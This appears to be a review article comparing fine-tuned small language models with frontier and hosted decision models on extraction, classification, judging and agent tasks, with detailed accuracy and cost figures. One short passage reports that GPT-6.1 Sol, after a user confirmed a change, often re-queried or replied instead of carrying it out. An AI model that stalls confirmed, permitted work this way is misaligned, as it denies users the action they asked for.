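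The answer keys also favour the fine-tuned models. The widest gap is on PG-Fiction, a set of passages from novels, where SmolLM3-3B scored 0.749 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.324. GPT-4o wrote the labels for this dataset. It was told to use 48 relations but added 90 more. A model trained on thousands of these labels can learn when GPT-4o used each relation, whereas GPT-5.4 was given only a list of the relations' names. When Christou and Tsoumakas counted the 90 extra labels as "no relation", GPT-5.4 rose to 0.440 and SmolLM3-3B to 0.757, narrowing the gap by a quarter.

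A model can also score higher when it generated the reference answers. In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark built from peer reviews of scientific papers, GPT-5-mini scored 0.915 F1 at extracting the reviewers' claims, but it had also generated the reference claims. The paper treats that score as an upper bound and uses o4-mini's 0.895 as the fair figure for a proprietary model.

The gap is smaller on the other literary dataset, Biographical, at 0.917 to 0.832. Christou and Tsoumakas consider this dataset a cleaner test because, they say, humans annotated it. But the title of the paper that introduced it describes it as "semi-supervised", which suggests that a program assigned many of the labels. About 23% of the test examples also appear word for word in the training data. Removing them lowered both scores by about a point and left the gap almost unchanged.

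Fine-tuned small models keep their lead on datasets that people labelled. On SemEval-2010 Task 8, which covers general relations such as cause and effect, Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.880 with two examples and 0.864 without, compared with 0.710 for GPT-5.4. Fine-tuning helps with this task, although the study doesn't show how much of the gap a better prompt would close.

Some of what fine-tuning teaches requires little understanding of the sentence. In CoNLL04, one of the general datasets, the types of the two names determine the relation. For example, a pair with a person followed by an organization always has the same label. A lookup table with no language model would score 1.000, while the best fine-tuned models scored 0.995 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.926.

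Christou and Tsoumakas also trained an ordinary classifier, RoBERTa, separately on each dataset. The version with 125 million parameters averaged 0.826 on general text and 0.796 on literary text. It scored higher than both frontier models on all nine datasets, so the task doesn't need a model that writes text.

Fine-tuning can also fail abruptly. One version of SmolLM3-3B, trained on the mixture without worked examples, began its replies with a reasoning marker instead of a label and scored zero on every dataset. One version of Qwen2.5-3B gave labels from other datasets and scored 0.277. The versions trained and tested with two examples had neither problem and scored 0.784 and 0.824.

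### Call transcripts

*Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing* (Manoharan, Nallusamy and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built at PayPal to check calls made by an automated debt-collection agent. The model fills in 18 fields for each transcript, including whether the agent disclosed that it is an AI, whether it made threats, and whether the call's recorded outcome (the "disposition") is correct.

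The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on 219 examples, 20 of which they wrote themselves. After the model answers, a program applies fixed rules to the transcript and overwrites some of the fields.

A compliance expert then reviewed the system's output for 53 new transcripts and marked each prediction as correct or incorrect. The system made no errors on 44 of the transcripts (83.0%). With so few transcripts, the 95% interval runs from about 71% to 91%. The expert checked the system's answers instead of labelling the transcripts first, which may have made agreement more likely.

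For the disposition field, the reported accuracy was 90.6%. The model reached it by answering "Pass" every time:

| | Model answers "Pass" | Model answers "Fail" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is "Pass" | 48 | 0 |
| Correct answer is "Fail" | 5 | 0 |

The check is meant to find calls whose outcome was recorded wrongly, and the model found none of the five. A one-line program that always prints "Pass" would be equally accurate and cost almost nothing, so it would come out ahead of the fine-tuned model on a plot of cost against accuracy for this field.

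Accuracy is therefore a poor choice for the vertical axis on a task like this. In the training data, 67% of the dispositions were correct, so the same behaviour would score 67% instead of 90.6% on calls with that mix.

Switching to F1 doesn't necessarily help. The model's F1 is 96/101, or 0.95, if "Pass" counts as the positive answer, which is higher than its accuracy, but zero if "Fail" does. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as for guessing. A plot for this task should use F1 with "Fail" as the positive answer, balanced accuracy, or the share of bad calls found alongside the share of false alarms, and should include a point for the program that always gives the most common answer.

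Manoharan and colleagues report the system's best result, 100% accuracy, on whether the agent disclosed that it is an AI. They credit the 20 examples they wrote in which the agent's disclosure is slightly wrong. But the rules require an exact phrase, and the program searches the transcript for that phrase and always overwrites the model's answer with the result. The 100% therefore shows that the text search works and is not evidence about the model or the added examples.

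The paper concludes that the system can match the accuracy of frontier models. It never measured their accuracy on these transcripts, though, and compares only speed and cost, assuming 10,000 transcripts a day:

| Option | Time per transcript | Cost per transcript | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on one A100 | 2 s | $0.013 | $4,020 |
| GPT-4o | 4 s | $0.025 | $7,500 |
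| Claude Sonnet | 6 s | $0.033 | $9,900 |
| Claude Opus | 10 s | $0.055 | $16,500 |
| API model with a 250,000-token prompt | 30–90 s | at least $0.65 | at least $195,000 |

The small model is 46% to 76% cheaper than the three ordinary API options. Its cost per transcript is the GPU's rent of $134 a day divided by 10,000 transcripts a day. At 5,000 transcripts a day, it would cost 2.7 cents per transcript, slightly more than GPT-4o.

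The last row gives the price of sending the entire training set with every request, since a prompt of 250,000 tokens is about as long as all 188 training transcripts combined. This is not a realistic alternative, and five examples would take about 7,000 tokens. The API prices come from a 2024 source, and GPT-4o was no longer a frontier model when the paper appeared in June 2026. The table is therefore a comparison with older models whose accuracy on the task is unknown.

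### What the small models learn

Two further studies help show what fine-tuning contributes. In *How Small Can You Go?*, Huang, Drietomský and colleagues (2026) tested every small model before and after training, but they tested no frontier models. Their task, from Mastercard, is to split the short text that identifies a card payment into ten fields, such as the merchant's name, city and phone number. Experts wrote the correct values, and the team used 6,125 of the records for training.

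Before fine-tuning, the best of the eight models, which has 4 billion parameters, reached a micro-F1 of 0.758. Fine-tuning raised its score to 0.966. Gemma 3 270M, which has 270 million parameters, went from almost zero to 0.874. Huang and colleagues picked the best stage of each training run by its score on the test data, which raises the final scores a little, but not enough to explain gains of 21 points or more.

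Some of the gain from fine-tuning is in format. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model returned exactly the ten required fields in 4% of its replies, although the values it did return were often right. After training, every model returned exactly the ten required fields in at least 95.6% of its replies.

Huang and colleagues avoid the problem with the disposition field by using micro-F1, which gives no credit for correctly leaving a field blank. Many fields should be blank; for example, only 5.4% of the records contain a website.

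In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues at the insurer John Hancock compared fine-tuned and commercial models at reading four fields from images of computer-generated cheques. They used 2,998 cheques for training and 750 for testing. After fine-tuning, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen2.5-VL reached F1 scores of 0.983 and 0.985. GPT-5 scored 0.928 zero-shot, only slightly better than the 0.921 the 7-billion-parameter model scored before fine-tuning.

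The gap looks small in these F1 scores, but the fine-tuned models got all four fields right on 88% and 89% of the cheques, compared with 42% for GPT-5 and 45% for GPT-4.1, the best commercial system by that measure. The share of cheques with all four fields right is more useful than F1 if a person has to correct every cheque that has a wrong field.

Dates account for much of the difference. The commercial systems scored between 0.468 and 0.795 on the date field, often returning other text on the cheque that looked like a date. The fine-tuned Qwen models had learned which part of the cheque to copy. Patel and colleagues tried five changes to GPT-4.1's prompt, including worked examples and an explicit date format, but its accuracy on dates rose only from about 79% to 81%.

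The same team's results were even more uneven on insurance application forms with 36 fields. Fine-tuned Qwen models got 92.7% of the fields right and GPT-4.1 got 76.8%. On the 22 ordinary text fields, the fine-tuned models and GPT-4.1 both scored about 93%, within a percentage point of each other. Nearly all of the gap came from nine checkbox fields, where GPT-4.1 was right 48% of the time and a fine-tuned model with 500 million parameters was right 99%.

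Fine-tuned models can also learn accidental patterns from their training data. In one case, every cheque in the training data was dated 2024. When Patel and colleagues gave the fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter Qwen model 400 Indian-style cheques from a different source, it returned the date "06/05/2024" for all of them, and its F1 fell from 0.983 to 0.593. They did not run the commercial models on those cheques, so the test does not show whether a frontier model would have done better.

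Small models sometimes score far below frontier models. In *Peerify*, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B scored 0.707 at extracting claims from reviews, while o4-mini scored 0.895. Claims are free text, with no fixed list of fields to learn.

The three main studies support a narrower conclusion than their titles and abstracts suggest. On contracts, a fine-tuned model was about as accurate as the best frontier model and cheaper for work that wasn't urgent. On relation extraction, fine-tuned models were clearly more accurate than frontier models given only a list of labels. The call-transcript study supports a claim about cost but not about relative accuracy. In the two studies that measured the accuracy of both kinds of model, the small models were trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples or more, while the frontier models were given none.

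The gap seems to depend on how much of the task consists of conventions that the prompt leaves out. It is small on contracts, where the lawyers' labels mostly follow the ordinary meaning of the fields, and largest on PG-Fiction, where GPT-4o made up most of the labels. A developer can estimate the benefit of fine-tuning by reading a sample of the frontier model's errors. If most of them break a rule that could be written down, adding the rule to the prompt is cheaper than fine-tuning and worth trying first. If the errors persist with the rule in the prompt, as they did with the dates on cheques, the case for fine-tuning is stronger.

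## Do they match them at classification?

The relation-extraction study tested classification, and fine-tuned models outperformed frontier models that were given only a list of labels. Airbnb's benchmark, published in November 2026, is a harder test because Gibson and Elmalaha also gave the frontier models a long prompt with worked examples and varied the amount of reasoning. They also included a decision model, so we can ask whether a frontier model is still the right comparison for a fine-tuned model.

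### Airbnb's policy classifier

The fine-tuned model is a version of Gemma 4 with 2 billion effective parameters (about 5 billion total). It learned the pricing policy from hundreds of thousands of examples and was tested on 10,000 others, each weighted separately in the score. Fine-tuning raised F1 from 0.563 to 0.902. The median response time was 35 milliseconds, and 99% of answers arrived within about 85 milliseconds, under the 200-millisecond limit.

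GPT-6.1 Sol had an F1 of 0.88 with the concise prompt. Gibson and Elmalaha describe the fine-tuned model as "on par with the best proprietary models". GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both had a median latency of about 900 milliseconds even at low reasoning effort, and their slowest answers took several seconds. More reasoning did not meaningfully improve either model's accuracy.

Larger untuned open models were generally slower and more accurate, but their accuracy levelled off well below the fine-tuned model's. Even on a single GPU, one of them, Gemma 4 31B, was faster and more accurate than GPT-6 Luna, the fastest proprietary model that writes text. The decision model Jev was the most accurate untuned model that answered within 100 milliseconds.

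The 2,700-word prompt added one to three points to the F1 of the proprietary generative models. That would put GPT-6.1 Sol between 0.89 and 0.91, level with the fine-tuned model, but Sol is too slow for Airbnb to use. The models that are fast enough gained little from the longer prompt and stayed far behind.

### One verdict against the best of many thresholds

For each model that returns a score, Gibson and Elmalaha used the threshold that worked best on the test set, while each generative model returned only a single verdict.

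Picking the threshold on the test data overstates the fine-tuned model's accuracy. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (Li, 2026) measured a related effect by choosing a threshold that missed 5% of positive cases on half of a data set, then applying it to the other half. In an unlucky split, the miss rate rose to between 10% and 17% on tasks with 100 to 200 positive cases, but only to 6–8% on a task with 800. Airbnb used 10,000 test examples, so picking the threshold on them probably didn't distort its figure much.

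The freedom to choose a balance between precision and recall matters more. Suppose a stricter threshold had raised GPT-6.1 Sol's precision from 0.82 to 0.90 and lowered its recall from 0.96 to 0.92. Its F1 would then have been 0.91, slightly above the fine-tuned model's. Nobody knows whether it could have reached those values, and a two-point lead is too small to be conclusive without knowing. Sampling error is also nearly as large as the lead. If a tenth of the examples were violations and all examples had equal weight, the error on GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 would be about 1.3 points either way.

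Gibson and Elmalaha reply that the choice of metric doesn't affect their conclusions, because accuracy and PR-AUC rank the models nearly identically. PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies. It needs a score, so it can't compare the fine-tuned model with a model that returns only a verdict. Accuracy can compare them, but metrics that rank many models similarly may still order the top few differently. The reply is convincing for the comparison between tuned and untuned open models, where every model had its best threshold and the tuned and untuned versions of the same model differ by 34 points.

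Airbnb could have run a fairer test by having each frontier model state a probability, setting a threshold on it, and comparing recall at a fixed high precision, which is closer to what Airbnb needs. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), a study of content moderation, collected such probabilities by requiring each frontier model to state how likely a comment was to be toxic.

### The saving depends on traffic

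The "1% of the cost" in the title holds at thousands of requests a minute. At that volume, the fine-tuned model still runs on one rented GPU, an RTX Pro 6000, while the frontier models with the concise prompt cost about 100 times the GPU's rent. The frontier models need the long prompt to match the fine-tuned model's accuracy, which adds another 20 to 40% to their cost. Jev costs nearly five times the rent. GPT-6 Luna costs about the same as Jev and is less accurate.

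Gibson and Elmalaha estimate that a frontier model costs as much as renting the GPU at roughly 15 to 30 requests a minute, or 0.65 to 1.3 million a month. If Jev costs a twentieth as much per request as a frontier model, it would cost as much as the GPU at about 300 to 600 requests a minute. The table gives rough costs on these assumptions, as multiples of the GPU's rent.

| Requests per minute | Frontier model, concise prompt | Jev, concise prompt | Fine-tuned model |
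|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 to 2 | 0.05 to 0.1 | 1 |
| 300 | 10 to 20 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 100 to 200 | 5 to 10 | 1 |

Some of the assumptions favour the APIs, including that 71% of input tokens come from the cache, which is more than Airbnb saw in practice. With a 90% discount on cached tokens, this cuts the input bill to 36% of its full price. If input made up the whole bill, the crossover without caching could fall to between 5 and 11 requests a minute.

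Other assumptions favour the GPU. The API prices are list prices, without negotiated discounts. A service that decides whether content goes online would probably need a second GPU in case the first failed, which would double every crossover.

The comparison leaves out the cost of labels. Hundreds of thousands of them could cost more than years of GPU rent if people had to write them for this purpose, or almost nothing if the company already had its moderators' decisions on file. The result still holds at Airbnb's own volume, because a 100-fold difference in cost is large enough to absorb these expenses. A company with 50 requests a minute should not expect a difference close to that.

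### Are decision models as accurate as generative ones?

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests Jev, which also appears in Airbnb's results, on marking texts against a rubric, or list of criteria. Companies often give this job to language models. The paper's 5,003 judgments come from seven public benchmarks with human labels, divided into nine panels. Some criteria need a yes or no, such as whether a chemistry answer mentions a certain fact, while others need a level on a scale, such as the quality of a learner's grammar.

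Jev made all the judgments for 6.3 cents in 29 seconds. When three generative models judged one criterion per request, GPT-5.6 Luna cost 29 times as much as Jev, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 66 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 325 times. Part of the difference is that each text had to be sent again for every criterion, whereas Jev answered all the questions about a text in one request. When the generative models also judged all the criteria in one request, they cost 16, 54 and 182 times as much as Jev.

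Across 27 accuracy comparisons (three models on nine panels), Jev was significantly ahead in four and significantly behind in four. Another eight fell within five points, and eleven were inconclusive. Rao and Callison-Burch chose the five-point margin after seeing the data. Four of the eight significant differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Some of the judging was poor, but this isn't visible in the averages. For five of the panels, the table gives the percentage of judgments that exactly matched the human label.

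| Panel | Jev | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Point of reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers (yes or no) | 81.0 | 77.8 | 76.1 | 79.2 | – |
| Health advice (yes or no) | 77.1 | 70.4 | 79.6 | 76.4 | – |
| Learner essays (five levels) | 13.4 | 14.1 | 29.8 | 15.0 | 51.4, a human rater |
| Assistant replies (five levels) | 48.6 | 39.2 | 54.6 | 46.8 | 60.0, a constant answer |
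| Long answers to questions (three or four levels) | 68.7 | 71.6 | 67.4 | 65.0 | 68.1, knowing only whether a person or ChatGPT wrote it |

On the yes-or-no panels, Jev is a good substitute for a cheap generative model. On the essays, it is as accurate as two of the three generative models, but none of the four models is useful there, because a program that always gives the same answer does better than all of them.

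The models also tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 84 most confident errors on the scaled panels and found that 96% of the generative models' verdicts matched Jev's wrong answer, when independent errors would have produced about 50%. They suspect that the human raters followed conventions missing from the rubric texts, though they formed this explanation after seeing the errors. If it is right, a more expensive model would not help much. They tried a higher tier from each company, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Jev was significantly behind in four of 27 comparisons and significantly ahead in two. They did not test the most capable models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

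Results on private data are similar. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging Tasks?* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) used customer calls from Dialpad, a phone-software company. No model is likely to have seen these calls in training. Across six classification tasks, such as naming the reason for a call, Jev averaged 75.5%. OpenAI's decision model, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, averaged 75.9%, and the generative GPT-6 Luna averaged 75.6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged slightly higher, at 77.4%.

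Most of that lead came from requests that matched none of the listed intents. When a request did match one, Jev found it 92% of the time, against 86% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When none applied, Jev said so only 22% of the time, against 85% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's own decision model scored 87% on these requests, so the weakness is not inherent in decision models. For a company whose customers often ask for something outside the listed intents, overall accuracy on a test set with few such requests would be a bad guide.

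Comparisons with the strongest models are fewer and smaller. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, a decision model scored just below the frontier models at moderating comments and cost roughly 20 to 300 times less, but the test covered only 56 comments. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) reports scores of 86.6% for Jev and 94.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol on JevBench, a public test of decision models. A million decisions cost $27 with Jev and $2,477 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap in scores is wider on questions that need reasoning.

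### What training adds to an open decision model

Jev is a hosted service, and its open counterpart Laya is much weaker without training. Li tested both models with identical inputs on eleven decisions that the software around an AI agent has to make, such as which tool to call or whether a document contains a hidden attack. Jev was more accurate on nine of them, by 10.8 to 46 points. The models tied on the other two, and neither did well. Jev predicted that a cheap language model could handle 99.5% of requests, which is no better than chance on a balanced test.

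Reversing the order of the options changed 30% of Laya's answers and 1.8% of Jev's. Laya also did badly with long lists, picking the right tool out of 50 random ones 54% of the time, while Jev never fell below 98.8% at any list length. Li traced this to Laya's code, where all the options share a limit of 192 tokens. With 50 options, the program cuts each description to about four tokens, which removes most of the text the model needs.

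Li's ranking of the two models is reliable, but their individual accuracies are not, because changing the wording of the instructions and the sample of cases moved accuracy by 5 to 15 points per task for both models. Li also did not fine-tune Laya, the open model, though its main attraction is that it can be adapted to one job. A company therefore can't use the comparison with the hosted model to predict how an open model would perform after training.

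Weng and colleagues at PayPal needed to classify about 148,000 records of programming sessions before using them as training data. A frontier model working as an agent cost $6.30 per 1,000 sessions and took 1.77 seconds per session, so classifying the whole collection once would have cost about $1,000 and taken 73 hours. The team would have had to repeat this whenever the categories changed. The stored labels were already out of date. On 376 sessions where two frontier models agreed, their answer matched the stored label only 101 times.

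The replacement is a fork of kev, an open decision model. The team trained 4-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions on 1,818 records labeled by a frontier model. The percentages below measure agreement with the frontier model on the 200 test sessions.

| Question | 4 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Is this programming work? | 85.0 | 83.0 |
| Is it in the company's own field? | 91.0 | 92.5 |
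| Which of eight kinds of work is it? | 68.0 | 69.5 |
| GPU cost per 1,000 sessions | $0.06 | $0.62 |

Training added 9.5 to 17 points over the original kev model. On the first question, the original agreed with the frontier model on about 72.5% of sessions, no better than the crude rule that checks for edited files. The two trained versions did not differ significantly, so the smaller one, at a tenth of the cost, is the sensible choice.

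Both versions still do poorly on the third question, recognising only two or three of the 18 sessions in which somebody built a new feature. The 91% agreement on the second question is near the practical limit, since two frontier models agreed with each other on 94.2% of an earlier set of sessions.

The trained model's cost of $0.06 per 1,000 sessions is about 1% of the frontier model's $6.30, but the frontier model was run in an expensive way. At the same token prices, plain requests of about 1,000 tokens would cost $2.10 per 1,000 sessions, which is still 35 times the trained model's cost.

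It would not be cheaper than Jev, which would charge about 4 cents per 1,000 sessions at 1,000 tokens per session. Weng and colleagues rejected a hosted decision model because the sessions contain source code and internal addresses that must not leave the company, and because a provider can change its model without the customer's consent.

### The nearest rival

If Jev costs about as much as running a small model on one's own GPU, the case for fine-tuning depends on accuracy. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) provide the broadest evidence in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* They took 24 published papers that had each built a classifier or a similar model, and tested Jev in place of those models on the papers' own 46 test sets, with the same label definitions and measures.

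With a prompt and no training, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 46 test sets. It did so on all eight where the published method had not learned from the task's labels, but on only four of the 38 where it had. The authors deliberately included many hard cases, so Jev might do better on a random selection of tasks, but the difference between the two groups is too large for the selection alone to explain.

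Where Jev fell short, the most common cause was a labelling convention that can't be inferred from the label's name. In one collection of hateful posts, the annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups. Jev applied the label literally, to 85 posts, while the annotators had applied it to 150.

*Decision Models for Financial NLP* (Liu, Huang and Yang, 2026) found the same advantage for fine-tuned models on financial text. It compared Jev and GPT-6 Luna's decision service with FinBERT, a family of small classifiers, on the three tasks that had a FinBERT version. The fine-tuned models led by 5.2 to 14.2 points. For example, FinBERT scored 92% and Jev 80% at telling whether a sentence makes a statement about the future. The test sentences came from the same collections as FinBERT's training data, so some may have appeared in both, which would exaggerate FinBERT's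 lead.

A company can also improve Jev without training it. Šuppa and Kopčan wrote a program that uses labelled examples to search for better questions, then fits a simple statistical model to Jev's answers. They measured progress as the share of the gap closed:

$$\frac{s - s_0}{s_{\text{paper}} - s_0}$$

where $s_0$ is Jev's score with a plain prompt, $s$ is the new score and $s_{\text{paper}}$ is the published method's. On a test of whether social-media posts support or oppose something, Jev rose from 60.7 to 77.0 and the published method had 81.2, so the search closed 80% of the gap.

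With 500 training labels and a separate validation set, the search closed a median of 72% of the gap over 13 tests, at a cost of $1.66 per test. Older kinds of small classifiers closed 59% with the same labels, and a 27-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with LoRA closed 97%. The authors developed their search on some of the same test data, which could inflate its result, but it also closed 72% on five tests added afterwards. Fine-tuning therefore still beats a well-prepared decision model, but by much less than it beats a model with a single plain prompt.

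Speed is harder to compare. Jev answered within 100 milliseconds at Airbnb. Li measured a median of 83 milliseconds from one location and 325 from another, and Liu and colleagues measured about 800 milliseconds. A company with a 200-millisecond limit has to measure response times from its own servers.

Two weeks after Jev's release, Raschka (2026) predicted in *Language Models for Text Classification* that Jev probably wouldn't be better, faster or cheaper on a narrow task than a classifier built for that task. The later studies support the prediction on accuracy. On price, it holds only with heavy, steady traffic, because below several hundred requests a minute Jev can cost less than the GPU needed to run the classifier.

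The fine-tuned model's nearest rival on price, and often on speed, is now a cheap API model. On accuracy, the nearest rival is often still a frontier model with a careful prompt, as at Airbnb, except where the label names accurately describe what the labels mean. Fine-tuning therefore accounts for less of the saving than a comparison with frontier models alone suggests. At the volume where a frontier model costs 100 times as much as Airbnb's GPU, switching to Jev would remove about 95% of the bill without any training labels. Fine-tuning would remove most of the rest, but its larger contribution would be higher accuracy than Jev's.

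## Where do frontier models keep their lead?

In the studies so far, a model mostly had to recognise something in a text and apply the right label, which labelled examples can teach. Small models have more trouble when the answer takes several steps of reasoning, and when the inputs differ from the examples they learned from. The evidence on reasoning is better than the evidence on unfamiliar inputs, because several studies gave small models and frontier models the same test items.

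### Choosing an agent's next action

An AI agent works towards a goal by taking one action at a time and observing the result. If the software lists the allowed actions, choosing the next one is a structured inference task. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested 17 fast systems on such choices, including Jev, Laya and several language models with reasoning switched off. For reference, they also ran GPT-6.1 Sol at medium reasoning effort.

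The main test has 19,663 situations from text-based simulators, customer service, web browsing, coding and other tool use. In one household example, the model receives the goal, everything the agent has done and observed, and 31 possible actions. The systems also answered factual questions about each situation, such as what the agent is carrying or whether its last action succeeded.

The table lists the cost-accuracy frontier, with GPT-6.1 Sol added at the top.

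| Model | Access | Share of correct actions | Cost per 1,000 situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | Own hardware | 0.166 | Less than Jev |
| Kev-9B | Own hardware | 0.626 | Less than Jev |
| Cygnet | Own hardware | 0.683 | Less than Jev |
| Decider-chat-31B | Own hardware | 0.719 | Less than Jev |
| Jev | API | 0.763 | $0.13 |
| Eikos-27B | Own hardware | 0.795 | About $0.19 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Own hardware | 0.811 | About $0.67 |
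| GPT-6.1 Sol | API | 0.884 | $9.84 |

Laya accepts only 512 tokens of input and is on the cost-accuracy frontier only because it is the cheapest model. Jev dominates OpenAI's decision model, which scored 0.706 for $0.29. The ranking of the models near Jev is uncertain because the costs of the self-hosted models assume a $2.50-an-hour GPU that runs continuously and handles one situation at a time. Batching would lower these costs, and idle time would raise them.

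GPT-6.1 Sol costs about 73 times as much as Jev. It makes 73 fewer errors per 1,000 situations than Gemma 4 31B and costs $9.17 more, or about 13 cents per error avoided. That is cheap if a wrong action means a wrong booking. The true cost per error avoided is probably lower, because GPT-6.1 Sol received each question in a separate request and was charged for the same text repeatedly, while other systems could answer several questions in one request.

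GPT-6.1 Sol's lead may also be larger than measured. Li and colleagues calculated the consequences of each choice marked wrong in the simulators and found that some were as good as the accepted answer. In the cooking games, this was true of 96% of the errors that GPT-6.1 Sol made after answering all the factual questions correctly.

On customer service, however, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.709, while Eikos-27B scored 0.843. When a user had just confirmed a change and the correct action was to make it, GPT-6.1 Sol often replied to the user or looked something up again instead. The scoring counts this as an error, although some companies might prefer the extra caution.

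### What the reasoning adds

In 73% of the cases where Jev chose the wrong action, it had answered every factual question about the situation correctly. To find out what went wrong, Li and colleagues generated 1,200 situations in which the model has to apply the first rule whose condition holds from an ordered list of four. The history contains all the necessary facts.

Jev chose correctly 79.1% of the time when given the full history, compared with 92.8% for GPT-6.1 Sol. It often skipped a rule that applied and used a later one, or acted on a true fact that had nothing to do with the rules, even though it could answer questions about the individual facts almost perfectly. When given only a list of the facts, it chose correctly every time.

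When Li and colleagues added Jev's own factual answers to the request, its score rose to 96.8%. When a program applied the rules to those answers, the score was 99.6%. So if a company can write its rules as code, a cheap model that only answers the factual questions can be more accurate than a frontier model that also applies the rules.

This worked much less well on the original benchmark. In a sample of 2,783 situations, adding Jev's own answers raised its score from 80.6% to 82.7%, while GPT-6.1 Sol reached 90.2% without help. Jev's main weakness in the household simulator was planning. A full summary of what the agent had observed improved its score by 4.7 points, but giving it the correct next sub-goal, such as fetching an object, improved it by 16.3 points. Jev identified that sub-goal on its own only 66.8% of the time.

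The fast models also tend to fail in the same situations. In 141 situations, fourteen of them all chose wrongly despite reading all the facts correctly, so a majority vote among the fourteen would not have helped. GPT-6.1 Sol chose correctly in 40% of those situations.

Li and colleagues did not fine-tune the models for these environments. Their results measure a frontier model's lead over general-purpose fast models, and a small model trained for one environment might do better than those fast models.

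### Checking whether an answer is right

Decision models have similar trouble verifying other models' answers. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) reports that an earlier study, *JEV-as-a-Judge*, found Jev competitive at ordinary preference judgments but 9 to 20 points behind frontier models at verifying correctness. Subramanian tested a newer version of Jev and 13 other decision models. The table gives some results on JudgeBench, where the judge has to pick the better answer in each of 350 pairs.

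| Judge | Accuracy | Accuracy with a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 66.6% | 88.0% |
| Jev | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| d1-ultra | 84.6% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | – |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 has no lead over the best decision model. Reasoning adds almost nine points to its score. It also raised the score of Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model the same size as Kev-4B, from 65.6% to 84.0%. But Qwen3.5-4B then took a median of 117 seconds per judgment on a laptop, compared with 0.7 seconds for Kev-4B, and was still nine points behind GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

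The last column shows a way around the problem. GPT-5.6 wrote a short reference answer to each question, and the decision model only checked whether each candidate answer agreed with it. This saves the most money when there are many candidate answers to the same question. When the judge had to pick a correct answer out of 16, one reference and 16 calls to Jev cost 0.51 cents per question, compared with 8.27 cents for GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

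Jev picked a correct answer for 90.8% of the questions and GPT-5.6 for 91.2%. With only 180 questions, an unpaired 95% interval for the difference extends about six points either way. The frontier model still does the hard part of the work, solving the problem, but it does this once instead of judging 16 candidates.

Reference answers don't help with every weakness. On long inputs, Subramanian found even the strongest decision models 10 to 12 points behind GPT-5.6.

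### Using tools over many steps

In *AgentFloor*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) looked for the difficulty level at which small models fall behind. They wrote 30 tasks, arranged in six levels, that an agent solves using eight simple tools for actions such as searching records or checking a constraint. The table compares GPT-5 with Gemma 4 26B, the best overall of the 16 small models they tested. Neither model was fine-tuned for the tasks.

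| Level | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 | 95% interval for Gemma's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions without tools | 100% | 80.0% | 8.9 to 33.3 |
| One tool call | 100% | 97.8% | 0 to 6.7 |
| Two calls, the second using the first's result | 73.3% | 82.2% | −24.4 to 6.7 |
| Choosing a path based on an earlier result | 53.3% | 51.1% | −13.3 to 17.8 |
| Combining several sources that may conflict | 40.0% | 42.2% | −20.0 to 15.6 |
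| Long plans under lasting constraints | 0% | 10.2% | −18.4 to −2.0 |
| All tasks | 60.0% | 59.6% | −5.1 to 5.8 |

Gemma's lead on the first level comes from a single task. GPT-5 failed that task in all nine runs because it summarised an incident in its own words, while the scoring program checked for certain keywords. Counting those summaries as correct would put GPT-5 about three points ahead overall.

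On the three middle levels, each with only five tasks, the intervals are too wide to show whether either model is better. GPT-5 has a clear lead only on the hardest level, where it passed 5 of 49 runs (about 10%) and Gemma passed none. Ministral 3, with 8 billion parameters, did better than GPT-5 on this level, passing 16% of its runs, although picking the best of 16 models after seeing the scores favours the small models. When the study appeared in May 2026, OpenAI was already selling newer models than GPT-5.

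On average, Gemma cost 0.22 cents per passed task on a Mac, while GPT-5 cost 3.27 cents, or 15 times as much. When Gemma ran on a rented H100, GPT-5 cost only 3 times as much. Gemma passed no tasks at the hardest level, regardless of spending, so these averages don't apply there.

### Training a small model for multi-step work

A small model can do much better at multi-step work after training for one domain. In *Mint-Agent*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 9 and 27 billion parameters to do financial research. This is harder than filling in fields from a given document, because the model has to find the right filings, extract figures for the right period and calculate with them.

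The training was also more elaborate than ordinary fine-tuning. The team generated tasks from company filings and market data, and used two larger open models to produce worked solutions. It trained the small models on the solutions that passed its checks, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded them only if the answer was correct and the evidence for it was sound. It trained separate specialist models for financial reasoning and long searches, then combined them into one.

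The table gives results on two versions of FinanceAgentBench, a benchmark of financial research questions.

| Model | Version 1.1 (50 tasks) | Version 2 (27 tasks) | Cost per task, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mint-Cu, 9 billion parameters | 68.0% | 42.0% | $0.069 |
| Mint-Ag, 27 billion parameters | 76.0% | 60.5% | $0.213 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.0% | 56.8% | $0.959 |

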